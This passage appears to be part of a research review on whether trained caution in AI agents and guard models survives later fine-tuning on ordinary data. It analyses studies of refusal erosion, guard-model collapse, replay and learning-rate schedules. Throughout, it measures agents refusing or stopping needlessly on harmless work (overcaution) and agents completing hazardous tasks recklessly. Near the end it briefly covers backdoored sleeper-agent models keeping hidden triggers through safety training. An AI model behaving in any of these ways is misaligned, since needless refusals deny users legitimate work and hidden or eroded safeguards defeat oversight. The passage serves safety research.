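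The programming results for Llama look more like lost caution. Its success on ordinary tasks did not change, but its refusals fell by almost 13 points and its harmful completions rose by 23. However, the two benchmarks may require different skills, so the model could have improved only at the harmful tasks.

Skills that an agent learns from safe tasks can carry over to hazardous ones. In an experiment with a robot arm, *HazardArena* (2026) paired safe instructions with hazardous ones, such as handing an object to a baby, that need the same movements. After fine-tuning on safe tasks only, the robot's controller completed 46.0% of the safe instructions and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. When the fine-tuning data also included refusals, it completed 47.4% of the safe instructions and 0.4% of the hazardous ones.

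Benign fine-tuning doesn't always reduce refusals either. Qwen refused more of the harmful web tasks after it, but the percentages fit a test of 73 tasks, in which case refusals rose only from two to eight. A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuned chat models on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, but fine-tuning in languages other than English pushed models towards either exaggerated compliance or exaggerated refusal. Further training on ordinary work could therefore make an agent more cautious.

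Hahm and colleagues' main results don't show how often the agents refused ordinary tasks before and after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the training also removed needless refusals, or calculate how much of the change was recalibration.

### What the fine-tuned agents still recognised

Hahm and colleagues examined whether the agents still recognised harmful requests. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. In the fine-tuned agents, the probe's average score over a harmful request still indicated harm, but its score at the last token before the reply was low. When the researchers added the probe's "harmful" direction to the Llama agent's activity at that position, the agent refused 95.9% of the harmful web tasks.

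The agent's first words seem to strongly affect whether it refuses. Before fine-tuning, Llama's most likely first word on a harmful web task was "I" (77% probability), usually followed by "can't". After fine-tuning, it opened with a hash sign 99% of the time, because its web actions began with a short note on what to click. When Hahm and colleagues then forced the agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

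A better opening avoided most of this loss. Hahm and colleagues had a language model write candidate openings and kept those that best led the agent to refuse harmful tasks but attempt ordinary ones. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when its reply began with such an opening, but 14.3% when an optimised sentence was added to the end of the user's request. Across models, the chosen openings lowered success on ordinary tasks by an average of 1.8%.

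These interventions suggest that fine-tuning changed how the agent starts a reply but left much of what it had learned about harm intact. The image classifiers described earlier similarly kept their features for rare classes after they stopped predicting those classes. If a natural-frequency stage damaged the file agent in this way, a small correction might restore its caution.

However, the probe learned from harmful chat requests, and it responded strongly to explicit terms such as "hacking tools". Hazardous requests to the file agent rarely contain such terms. A request to delete a duplicate folder looks the same whether or not the folder holds the only copy of a contract, so the agent has to check the disk. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit of checking would survive as well.

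### The collapse of a guard model

Developers sometimes add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the agent. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from a general collection of harmless instructions. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for words indicating refusal or compliance.

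Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%. It did not comply with any of the prompts, but all of its replies became ambiguous, which Hossain and colleagues describe as off-topic and incoherent. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, and LlamaGuard's rose from 5% to 15%. In a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

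The distance between Granite Guardian's average internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 20.4 to 0.04. This was forgetting rather than recalibration, because the model could no longer tell the two apart. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are especially fragile because they store the distinction in a few internal directions. In Granite Guardian, 77% of the change in internal activity was along the directions that had separated harmful from harmless prompts. Three models are too few to establish this explanation.

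The result also has limited bearing on a natural-frequency stage. The guard was trained to follow general instructions, a different job from screening, whereas the file agent would keep doing its intended work. A model that replies incoherently to everything may also be broken more generally. The word search suits these classifiers poorly too, since it marked 90% of LlamaGuard's replies as ambiguous before any fine-tuning. Still, developers who rely on a guard to catch hazards that the agent misses shouldn't assume that the guard will keep working after further training on ordinary data.

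### Careful behaviour that persisted

Plaut expected to find the same erosion in agents that handle legitimate but risky requests, but found much less of it. The experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another grades the agent. The grader gives separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut removed the safety criteria from the grader's original helpfulness instructions, so an agent that completes a task recklessly can score 3 for helpfulness.

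The experiment had four steps:

1. 27 language models attempted all 144 tasks, which produced 3,888 transcripts. Two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each one.
2. Plaut paired transcripts of the same task whose scores differed by at least 2. The better one became the chosen output and the other the rejected output for direct preference optimisation. Safety and helpfulness each had their own set of pairs.
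3. Four models trained on these pairs: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Some trained for safety and then for helpfulness, some in the reverse order, and others for one goal alone or for both at once. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
4. Each model trained on half of the tasks and took its test on the other half. The grader in the test was always the one that had not scored the model's training data. Plaut repeated the whole procedure with three random divisions of the tasks.

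Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B responded to a request to raise a patient's medication dose by guessing 1,500 mg and overwriting an existing order. After safety training, it asked the user for the new dose. Between the two transcripts, the safety score rose from 1 to 3 and the helpfulness score fell from 3 to 2.

To measure how much of this improvement survived, Plaut defined persistence as:

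persistence of safety = [safety(S,H) − safety(H)] ÷ [safety(S) − safety(H)]

S is an agent trained only for safety, H only for helpfulness, and S,H for safety and then helpfulness. A persistence of 1 means that the helpfulness stage removed none of the safety gained in the first stage, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For Phi 4, the safety scores averaged over both graders were 2.66 for S, 1.55 for H and 2.39 for S,H, so persistence was (2.39 − 1.55) ÷ (2.66 − 1.55), or 76%.

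The average over the four models was 84%. Plaut repeated the experiment with a looser and a tighter limit on how far each stage could move the model, and got the same average both times. Individual models ranged from 76% (Phi 4) to 93% (Llama) with the looser limit, and from 64% (NeMo) to 105% (Qwen) with the tighter one. Values above 100% are probably noise. A larger set of LoRA weights gave averages of 80% and 92%.

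When helpfulness training came first and safety training second, helpfulness persisted at only 11% with the looser limit and 4% with the tighter one. Each stage let the model drift equally far from where it began that stage, so Plaut argues that the limit on drift can't explain why safety persisted and helpfulness did not.

### How much caution the later training removed

Safety persisted in Plaut's agents, so they also did not regain most of the helpfulness they had lost. The table gives scores for the looser limit, averaged over the four models and both graders.

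| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points, and the helpfulness stage recovered about 0.14 points, less than a fifth of the loss. With the tighter limit, it recovered a little over a quarter. If the lost helpfulness reflects excess caution, the helpfulness stage left most of that caution in place.

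That condition is uncertain because ToolEmu has no set of harmless tasks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which tests whether agents become safer when they have permission to quit, describes all 144 tasks as high-stakes scenarios. In such tasks, stopping to ask a question reduces helpfulness but is often the right response. The scores therefore don't measure how often Plaut's agents would stop needlessly in an ordinary office.

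Across all the training arrangements, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness. The relationship was roughly linear (R² = 0.77), and training for both goals at once followed the same trend. GPT-5.1 scored well on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. An agent can earn full marks for safety and helpfulness by using its tools to find a safe approach and then finishing the task, but none of the trained models did this consistently.

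On average, the helpfulness stage moved the safety-trained agents about a sixth of the way back along this line, but this average combines two different results. Among agents that Qwen 3 32B graded, safety barely changed (2.53 before, 2.55 after) and helpfulness rose from 1.42 to 1.65. Among those that GPT-5 mini graded, safety fell from 2.25 to 1.94 and helpfulness rose only from 1.55 to 1.59. The average alone would look like mild recalibration, in which an agent trades some caution for more completed work.

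Measured by the persistence formula, agents graded by Qwen kept nearly all of their safety gain, and agents graded by GPT-5 mini kept about 70%. The gap is similar with the tighter limit. The grader or the training data could explain it, because each group was also trained on its own grader's scores. GPT-5 mini gives nearly every model lower safety scores than Qwen does, and it is much safer on these tasks. If GPT-5 mini judges risk more accurately, the 84% average is somewhat too high, and part of the safety loss brought little benefit.

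Plaut also considers it unlikely but possible that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective, and the scores give some reason to take this seriously. Helpfulness training alone left the average helpfulness of the original models unchanged, and it lowered Llama's from 2.36 to 2.07 with one grader and from 2.15 to 1.83 with the other. The original models may have had little room to improve by this method, but the safety-trained agents had plenty and still improved only slightly. Because the helpfulness training had so little effect on helpfulness, the experiment is a weak test of whether safety training survives later training.

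### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Behaviour at risk | Later training | Hazards in later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests | Imitation of ordinary web or programming tasks | None | Refusals fell in six of eight comparisons |
| Hossain and colleagues | Flagging harmful prompts | Imitation of general instructions | None | Refusals fell in two of three models |
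| Plaut | Acting carefully on legitimate requests | Preference optimisation for helpfulness | Nearly every task | 84% of the safety gain persisted |

#### Refusing and acting carefully

Plaut suggests that careful action may survive because it overlaps with being helpful. An agent that looks up the right dose is safer and also does the job better, so helpfulness training should be less likely to undo that behaviour. Refusal shares little with the behaviour that helpfulness training rewards. Plaut does not test this hypothesis, but cites a contrasting 2025 result from Zhan and colleagues, who found that training search agents to be helpful weakened their safety, defined there as declining harmful requests. No experiment has yet tested careful action and refusal under the same later training.

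Refusal and careful action seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three proprietary models made a tool call on 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests, and 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses after such a call were harmful, so a model could make the call and still give a harmless response. Gupta and colleagues found that the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker in four of five models when they chose an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe. Even if a developer could restore the file agent's refusals after its last stage, the agent might still not check for a second copy of the contract.

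Refusals could also be fragile because of their wording. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in Hahm and colleagues' web test began with "I cannot". According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), training on such formulaic refusals links many different harmful prompts to a narrow set of replies, which models learn easily and lose easily under benign fine-tuning. The paper also reports that constructing the target replies differently improved retention. Plaut's agents learned from a much wider range of behaviour, including questions about the particular task, which fits this explanation. However, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* deals with replies to harmful prompts and doesn't test careful use of tools.

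#### Training methods

In supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, every example shows the agent going ahead. Plaut's comparisons discouraged caution less, because helpfulness scores in the training transcripts had almost no correlation with safety scores (R² = 0.01). A chosen transcript was about as likely to show careful behaviour as a rejected one, so preferring helpful transcripts could raise helpfulness without teaching recklessness. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same agent and tasks, so we don't know how much this difference affected the results.

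LoRA, which restricts how much of a model can change, is not a sufficient explanation. Plaut used it throughout, but Hossain and colleagues also used it, with even fewer added weights, and Granite Guardian still collapsed. Other training details may matter more. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, reports that changing the optimiser settings reduced harmful compliance after benign fine-tuning from 16% to under 5%.

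The stage at which a model learns safety could matter too. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that models that learned safety during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, lost little of it in benign fine-tuning, while models that learned it only from later instruction training were less robust. But Plaut's agents learned their caution late and mostly kept it, so early learning isn't necessary in every setting.

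#### Overlap between the two stages

Plaut used the same tasks in both training stages. Agents continued to encounter underspecified prescriptions and full disks during the helpfulness stage, which may have kept their careful responses in use. The agents in Hahm and colleagues' study met no harmful requests during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not correct them as their refusals weakened. Plaut's agents probably also benefited from safety training on the same kind of task as the test. Hahm and colleagues tested whether refusals that developers had trained for other purposes would survive in web and programming agents.

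Overlap also matters for removing excess caution. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 248 matched examples reduced needless refusals far more than about 22,000 general instructions did.

A learned response can sometimes survive further training that doesn't include the situations that trigger it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that models trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared could keep doing so after safety training without the trigger. According to Hossain and colleagues, Min and colleagues later found that methods for removing such triggers could suppress the behaviour but leave the model able to relearn it from very few examples. A response to a rare hazard could survive in the same way if the hazard has a distinctive sign that never appears in ordinary work. Most of the file agent's hazards have no such sign. For example, the folder with the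 only copy of a contract looks much like thousands of folders that are safe to delete.

Some of these explanations have experimental support. Hahm and colleagues restored refusals by changing either the opening of the reply or the agent's internal activity. Plaut varied the order of training, the limit on drift and the size of the LoRA weights, but the difference between safety and helpfulness remained. The effects of the type of behaviour, the training method and the overlap between stages are still hypotheses, because all three vary together across studies.

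### What a natural hazard rate could change

None of the later stages contained hazards at a natural rate. For the file agent, a stage of 5,000 office episodes with a hazard rate of 1% would include about 50 hazards, each with the correct response if developers label them well. These examples could slow the erosion that Hahm and colleagues observed. The 81 refusals in Kang and colleagues' data had a large effect on harm, which suggests that a few examples can matter, although those refusals made up a larger share of their training set than the 50 hazards would here.

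Those 50 hazards would not protect every kind of safe behaviour equally. If they were spread at random over 50 equally common types, about 37% of the types would not appear at all. The file agent might see one or two examples involving overwritten drafts but none involving exposed passwords, in which case its later training would resemble Hahm and colleagues' with respect to passwords.

Plaut's experiment was a harsher test than a natural-frequency stage because its helpfulness scores ignored safety, so training could reward an agent for recklessly finishing a task that was really dangerous. A well-scored natural-frequency stage would never reward the file agent for deleting the only copy of a contract. But Plaut's test was also gentler in one way, because its agents met risky situations constantly. The file agent would go through about 99 harmless episodes, most of which would favour carrying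 on, for every hazardous one.

The large majority of harmless episodes should also correct the agent's expectations. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) provides some evidence that language-model agents can learn a base rate from experience. The study used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on a text game of household tasks, where 5.7% of the measured steps led to success. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the training variant.

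The agent's ability to rank whole tasks by their chance of success changed little with training. Even before training, it succeeded in 56% of the quarter of tasks in which it was most confident early in the episode, compared with 20% of all tasks. Recalibration should produce this pattern, a large shift in confidence with little change in discrimination. But the study measured confidence in success, and an agent that estimates danger correctly may still respond to it badly. The training also taught the agent to report its confidence directly, whereas a natural-frequency stage would have to change its expectations through the tasks themselves.

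A direct test would take copies of the same hazard-trained agent and give them final training stages that differ only in hazard rate, for example 0%, 1% and 30%. If refusals and checks eroded at 0% but not at 1%, the few natural hazards would be enough to maintain them. If they eroded equally at both rates, the difference between no hazards and a few would matter less than the lack of frequent practice. The 30% stage would show how much of any change comes from additional training itself. Each version would need to be tested on hazards and on closely matched harmless tasks, which ToolEmu lacks.

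Such a test would not take much compute for a small model. Plaut reports that each training arrangement took about 20 GPU-hours, including evaluation. At that rate, three hazard rates with three random seeds each would take about 180 GPU-hours, plus the compute for the initial hazard training and a larger test set. Plaut's full set of experiments took about 400 GPU-days.

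## How the length, learning rate and data mix of the last stage affect forgetting

A natural-frequency stage of 5,000 office episodes would contain about 50 hazards. If these were spread at random over 50 equally common types, the file agent would never see about 18 of the types and would see another 18 or so exactly once. Developers would need about 15,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including any particular type, and about 35,000 for the same chance of including all 50.

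With 32 episodes per batch, about 113 of the stage's 156 updates include no hazardous episodes. These updates can still change how the agent responds to hazards, because the same weights produce its behaviour in both ordinary and hazardous episodes.

The size of this side effect depends on gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss (the training error) on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one small update on ordinary episodes:

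change in hazard loss ≈ −learning rate × (ordinary gradient · hazard gradient)

The dot product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and ordinary practice then improves how the agent handles hazards. When it is negative, ordinary practice makes the agent worse at handling them, and only training on the hazards in the data counteracts this. If hazards make up 1% of the data and the two gradients are equally long, the average update worsens the response to hazards whenever the cosine of the angle between the gradients is below −0.01. At a 30% hazard rate, the cosine would have to be below −0.43. An agent that handles hazards well starts with a small hazard gradient, so training on hazards has only a weak counteracting effect until the agent has begun to forget.

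*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and task performance conflict during fine-tuning. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that when random noise was added to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, there was a noise level at which the model's safety had disappeared but its general usefulness was declining only slowly. Training doesn't change weights at random, but the result suggests that it takes less change to the weights to damage refusals than to damage ordinary skills.

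### What data annealing shows about late data

Developers often finish pretraining a language model on a smaller, selected data mix, rich in mathematics or code, while lowering the learning rate. This practice is called data annealing, and the stage is often called mid-training. A low learning rate limits how much the late data can change the model.

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the file agent's last stage, the final tenth of the episodes accounts for only 1% of the stage's summed learning rate. About five of the 50 hazards fall in that tenth, and a hazard type that appears only there has almost no effect on the agent.

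Pretraining experiments confirm that a falling learning rate can reduce the benefit of data seen late in training. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens sorted from lowest to highest quality. This order clearly beat random shuffling when the learning rate was constant, but the advantage shrank under the usual decay. Lowering the rate less steeply and averaging the last few saved versions of the model raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random shuffling.

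*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) used more than 250 runs to compare ways of adding a fixed amount of mathematics text late in training. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, the models learned the mathematics better if it was added earlier, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, they learned it better if it came last and unmixed. In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the rate fell, the best result came from keeping the rate high after adding the mathematics and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of that period.

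Other results point the same way:

- Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, placed a small amount of mathematics text at the end of training. Lowering the learning rate only over the last 10% of training, instead of throughout, was worth as much as having 28 times more mathematics text.
- *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the share of curated data in the last tenth of training. This helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually all along.
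- *Straight to Zero* (2025) retested finished models on their own training batches. Models whose learning rate had fallen to zero did best on batches from slightly before the end, whereas models with a constant rate overfitted to the last batches.
- *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) inserted the same high-quality data at different points in training, and found that the best point can come well before the end.

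A short natural-frequency stage at a low learning rate may leave the file agent's excess caution in place because the updates are too small. Developers who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the hazard rate doesn't matter. A higher learning rate would give the natural-frequency data more influence, but it could also do more damage to the agent's response to hazards.

The learning rate in the earlier stage matters too. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never fallen during pretraining. Kotha and Liang likewise recommend starting fine-tuning from a version saved before the learning rate falls. By analogy, developers who plan to finish with a natural-frequency stage might keep the learning rate high throughout the enriched stage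 and lower it only near the end of the natural-frequency stage. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects an agent's caution.

These lessons about the learning rate probably carry over to agent training, which uses the same kind of update. The data mixes don't carry over, because a pretraining mix is a choice of subjects, such as 10% mathematics and 90% web text, and doesn't represent how often anything happens in use. Data annealing also raises the share of the material that developers most want the model to learn. In that respect, it is closer to ending an agent's training on hazards than on ordinary office work.

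### How much replay prevents forgetting

Replay, which mixes examples from an earlier training stage into a later one, is the standard protection against forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much replay language models need. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and mathematics problems, using between 300,000 and 30 million new tokens. Web text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mix, for a total of 1,500 runs.

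They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on web text. As a rule of thumb, 1% of replay was enough to limit forgetting, and it hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. A formula fitted the results closely:

rise in loss = A × D^β ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of new text, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. With their constants, 1% replay removes about half of the first term for Wikipedia articles and 96% of it for mathematics problems, which differ from web text far more than Wikipedia articles do.

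That 1% is also the file agent's natural hazard rate, but hazards at that rate won't necessarily keep the model from forgetting how to handle them. Replayed web text exercises a wide range of what a model has learned, and a model could lose one rare skill while its average loss on web text stayed level. Each of the file agent's 50 types of hazard would also make up only 0.02% of the last stage. At that share of replay, the formula gives a reduction of between 3% and 54%, depending on the kind of new text. The formula is only a rough guide here because it describes web text, not hazards.

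The variety of the replayed data also affects forgetting. When Bethune and colleagues kept replay at 1% but drew it from a small pool of web text, long fine-tuning runs repeated the same passages many times. The models overfitted to those passages and forgot more of the rest. Replaying the same 50 transcripts repeatedly may likewise preserve the agent's response to those 50 cases and little else.

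Replay doesn't have to slow learning of the new task. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations of web navigation, and mixing in general instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. However, in their smaller experiments, replay helped most when the target data had been scarce earlier in training, and it stopped helping when the model had already seen most of that data. The file agent has already practised on thousands of harmless office episodes, so replay is unlikely to make it much better at them. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also found that replay stopped helping the new task when the learning rate was constant.

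### Gentler updates

Smaller, smoother updates can reduce forgetting without any replay. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 14,400 harmless instructions and answers. Larger batches, a lower learning rate, and combining the gradients of several batches before each update all reduced harmful responses. The researchers made more passes through the data to make up for slower learning. The best settings cut harmful responses from 16.0% to 4.6% and raised the usefulness score from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10.

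The choice of ordinary data made an even larger difference. The model gave harmful responses 18.5% of the time after training with a second harmless data set, but only 0% to 0.2% of the time after training with a third. The researchers suspected that the third set was closer to typical safety data, but the similarity they measured was too low to explain the result. Two natural-frequency stages with the same hazard rate could therefore affect safety quite differently if they contain different office tasks.

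The study also tested weight averaging, which blends each new version of the model with a running average of earlier ones. This reduced harmful responses to 2.7%. Heavier averaging reduced them to zero but lowered the usefulness score from 4.3 to 3.3, because the model learned less from the new data.

A further test of excess caution uses WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests in a similar style. Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful response, then the share of harmless requests that the model handled acceptably. The number in brackets is an approximate d', calculated by counting harmless requests that were not handled acceptably as false alarms. The A-GEM method stores safety examples and adjusts any update that would worsen the model's average performance on them.

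| Fine-tuning method | Llama-2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 57.5% / 80.5% (0.7) | 83.1% / 88.6% (0.2) | 80.0% / 82.9% (0.1) |
| Best settings | 48.9% / 74.8% (0.7) | 66.7% / 80.0% (0.4) | 65.7% / 77.6% (0.4) |
| A-GEM | 43.9% / 67.6% (0.6) | 54.5% / 78.6% (0.7) | 49.5% / 76.7% (0.7) |
| Weight averaging | 37.3% / 80.0% (1.2) | 70.6% / 87.6% (0.6) | 49.4% / 78.6% (0.8) |

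In Llama, the best settings and A-GEM reduced harmful responses mainly by keeping the model more likely to refuse any request. In the other two models, they also left the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Weight averaging improved that ability in all three models, but lowered scores on harmless requests by between half a point and just over four points.

The study gives no WildJailbreak results for the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how overcautious they were. But the Llama results illustrate the risk that updates small enough to preserve the file agent's caution about real hazards could also preserve its refusal to empty temporary folders.

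### Learning from the agent's own attempts

The training method also affects forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from outputs it has just produced. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while those that reached the same level on the new task through supervised fine-tuning forgot much more, especially after training on mathematics.

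Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence, the average over the old model's outputs of the log ratio of old to new probability. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, and 71% in language models. The size of the weight change explained much less in the small network (34% to 58%). *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* found that larger weight changes went with more harmful responses, but it measured refusals rather than general skills, so the two results don't contradict each other.

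In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, forgetting depended on how far the training data lay from what the model already did, rather than on whether training was supervised or used reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they gave the small network correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing outputs. Supervised training on outputs from a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning.

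Developers could apply this to the file agent by letting it attempt the office episodes, keeping the attempts that finish the job safely, and fine-tuning on those instead of on transcripts from people or other models. They could also track the KL divergence on ordinary episodes, which doesn't require any episodes with hazards. However, the stage is meant to cause some divergence. An agent that used to stop in 20% of harmless episodes and now stops in 3% has a divergence of at least 0.23 from that change alone.

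The study did not test safety behaviour, and other evidence is less reassuring. The Pong agent learned from its own play and still lapsed, and reinforcement learning weakened two driving models' response to hazards. But Plaut's agents kept most of their caution after training on transcripts mostly from other models. The KL divergence may predict how much an agent forgets overall, but it doesn't identify which skills the agent loses.

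### How much safety data to mix in

Chat models often need only a small share of refusals in their training data to respond safely to most harmful prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that when refusals made up about 5% of the data, this was often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety examples improved safety less and less, while refusals of harmless prompts rose noticeably. Small sets of carefully selected examples gave a better balance. In *DataRx*, a few examples from a good safety data set sharply reduced harmful responses, but adding more from the same set sometimes increased them again. The paper suggests that the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

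Over-refusal can become extreme when the training data contains no harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models only on disguised harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model went from refusing 20–22% of similarly disguised harmless requests to refusing 74–84%, and from refusing 4.5% of plain harmless requests to refusing 32–36%. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model refused 90–94% of the disguised harmless requests.

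*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese chat model, gives the most direct test of the data mix. The developers first added refusal examples without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 11%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. They then varied that share from 10% to 60% and held everything else constant. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% at 10% general data to 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Safety began to decline at 40% general data, before over-refusal reached its lowest point.

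The over-refusal figures are consistent with a test of only 34 harmless prompts, so the final rise could come from two prompts. All of these mixes were also far from the file agent's 1%. The results support the view that proportions affect caution, but they don't show what happens when safety examples become very rare.

The wording of the examples matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusal statements, on explanations of why a request was harmful, or on both. Explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals across sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. This suggests training the file agent on demonstrations that explain what makes a particular folder irreplaceable, rather than ones in which the agent simply stops.

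### Replaying hazards without raising the hazard rate

Replaying hazards in the last stage helps the agent remember how to handle them, but it also raises the hazard rate that the agent learns. Suppose replayed hazards make up 5% of the file agent's last stage. The total hazard rate is then about 6% instead of 1%, and the folder that nobody has opened for a year appears to have a 24% chance of being a hazard, when its true chance in the office is 4.8%. If a lost file is 10 times as bad as an interruption, an ideal learner would stop at that folder needlessly.

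A smaller amount of replay does much less harm. At 1% replay, the total hazard rate is 2% and the unopened folder appears to have a 9.2% chance of being a hazard, just under the 10% at which stopping becomes worthwhile. The 50 replayed episodes are enough to include every type of hazard once, whereas natural sampling would miss about 18 types. However, the agent would stop needlessly at cues that are about 5.5 to 11 times as common in hazardous episodes as in harmless ones. This compromise works only because the natural rate is already 1%. If hazards occurred once in 10,000 episodes, the same replay would multiply the rate by about 100.

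Developers could go further by replaying only clear hazards, which would give an ideal learner no reason to distrust ambiguous folders. The replayed part of each episode would have to begin after the evidence has appeared. Otherwise, the agent would also learn that checking an ordinary folder often uncovers a disaster. This proposal is an inference from the theory, and no study described here has tried it in an agent's natural-frequency stage. The closest result is from the driving model trained on data that was one-third hazards, which learned to brake for plainly visible obstacles with little sign of overcaution.

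**Pairing each hazard with a safe lookalike** has been tested more, though only in chat and driving models. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the numbers of safety examples and examples that discourage over-refusal, and found the best balance with 1,200 of each. Equal numbers can teach a model which details separate the two kinds of case, but they do little to correct the hazard rate. If 25 of the 50 replayed hazards involve an unopened folder, adding one safe unopened folder for each lowers the apparent chance of a hazard only from 9.2% to 8.8%. The file agent would need about 20 safe lookalikes for each of those hazards to bring the chance back to 4.8%.

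With **down-weighting**, developers would replay hazards often and use importance weights to restore the natural 1% rate, much as prioritised replay does. The agent would practise on more types of hazard, but on average the training would counter forgetting no more strongly than an ordinary natural-frequency stage. Weighting to match a hazard rate is untested in language-model agents, though researchers have tried related schemes in chat models, with mixed results. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that fixed weights on the safety and task losses failed to resolve the conflict between them. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues instead learn a weight for each fine-tuning example, so that the weighted data as a whole moves closer to a trusted safe set and further from a harmful one.

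The remaining option is to **penalise change on hazard prompts alone**. Developers would keep a copy of the agent from the end of the enriched stage and penalise the new agent whenever its responses to stored hazards diverge from the copy's. Shenfeld and colleagues note that a large model has too many earlier tasks for anyone to measure its drift on all of them, but a list of hazards is short enough. The list should again contain only clear hazards. An ambiguous hazard looks just like many harmless episodes, so holding the agent to its old response there would also preserve its needless stops.

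This exact penalty is also an inference, but researchers have tested similar methods in chat models. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, a general penalty on changes to the weights lowered harmful responses from 16.0% to 14.4% on one data set and had no effect on another. A-GEM, which uses only safety examples, lowered them to 0.6% and 2.3% but reduced usefulness on both.

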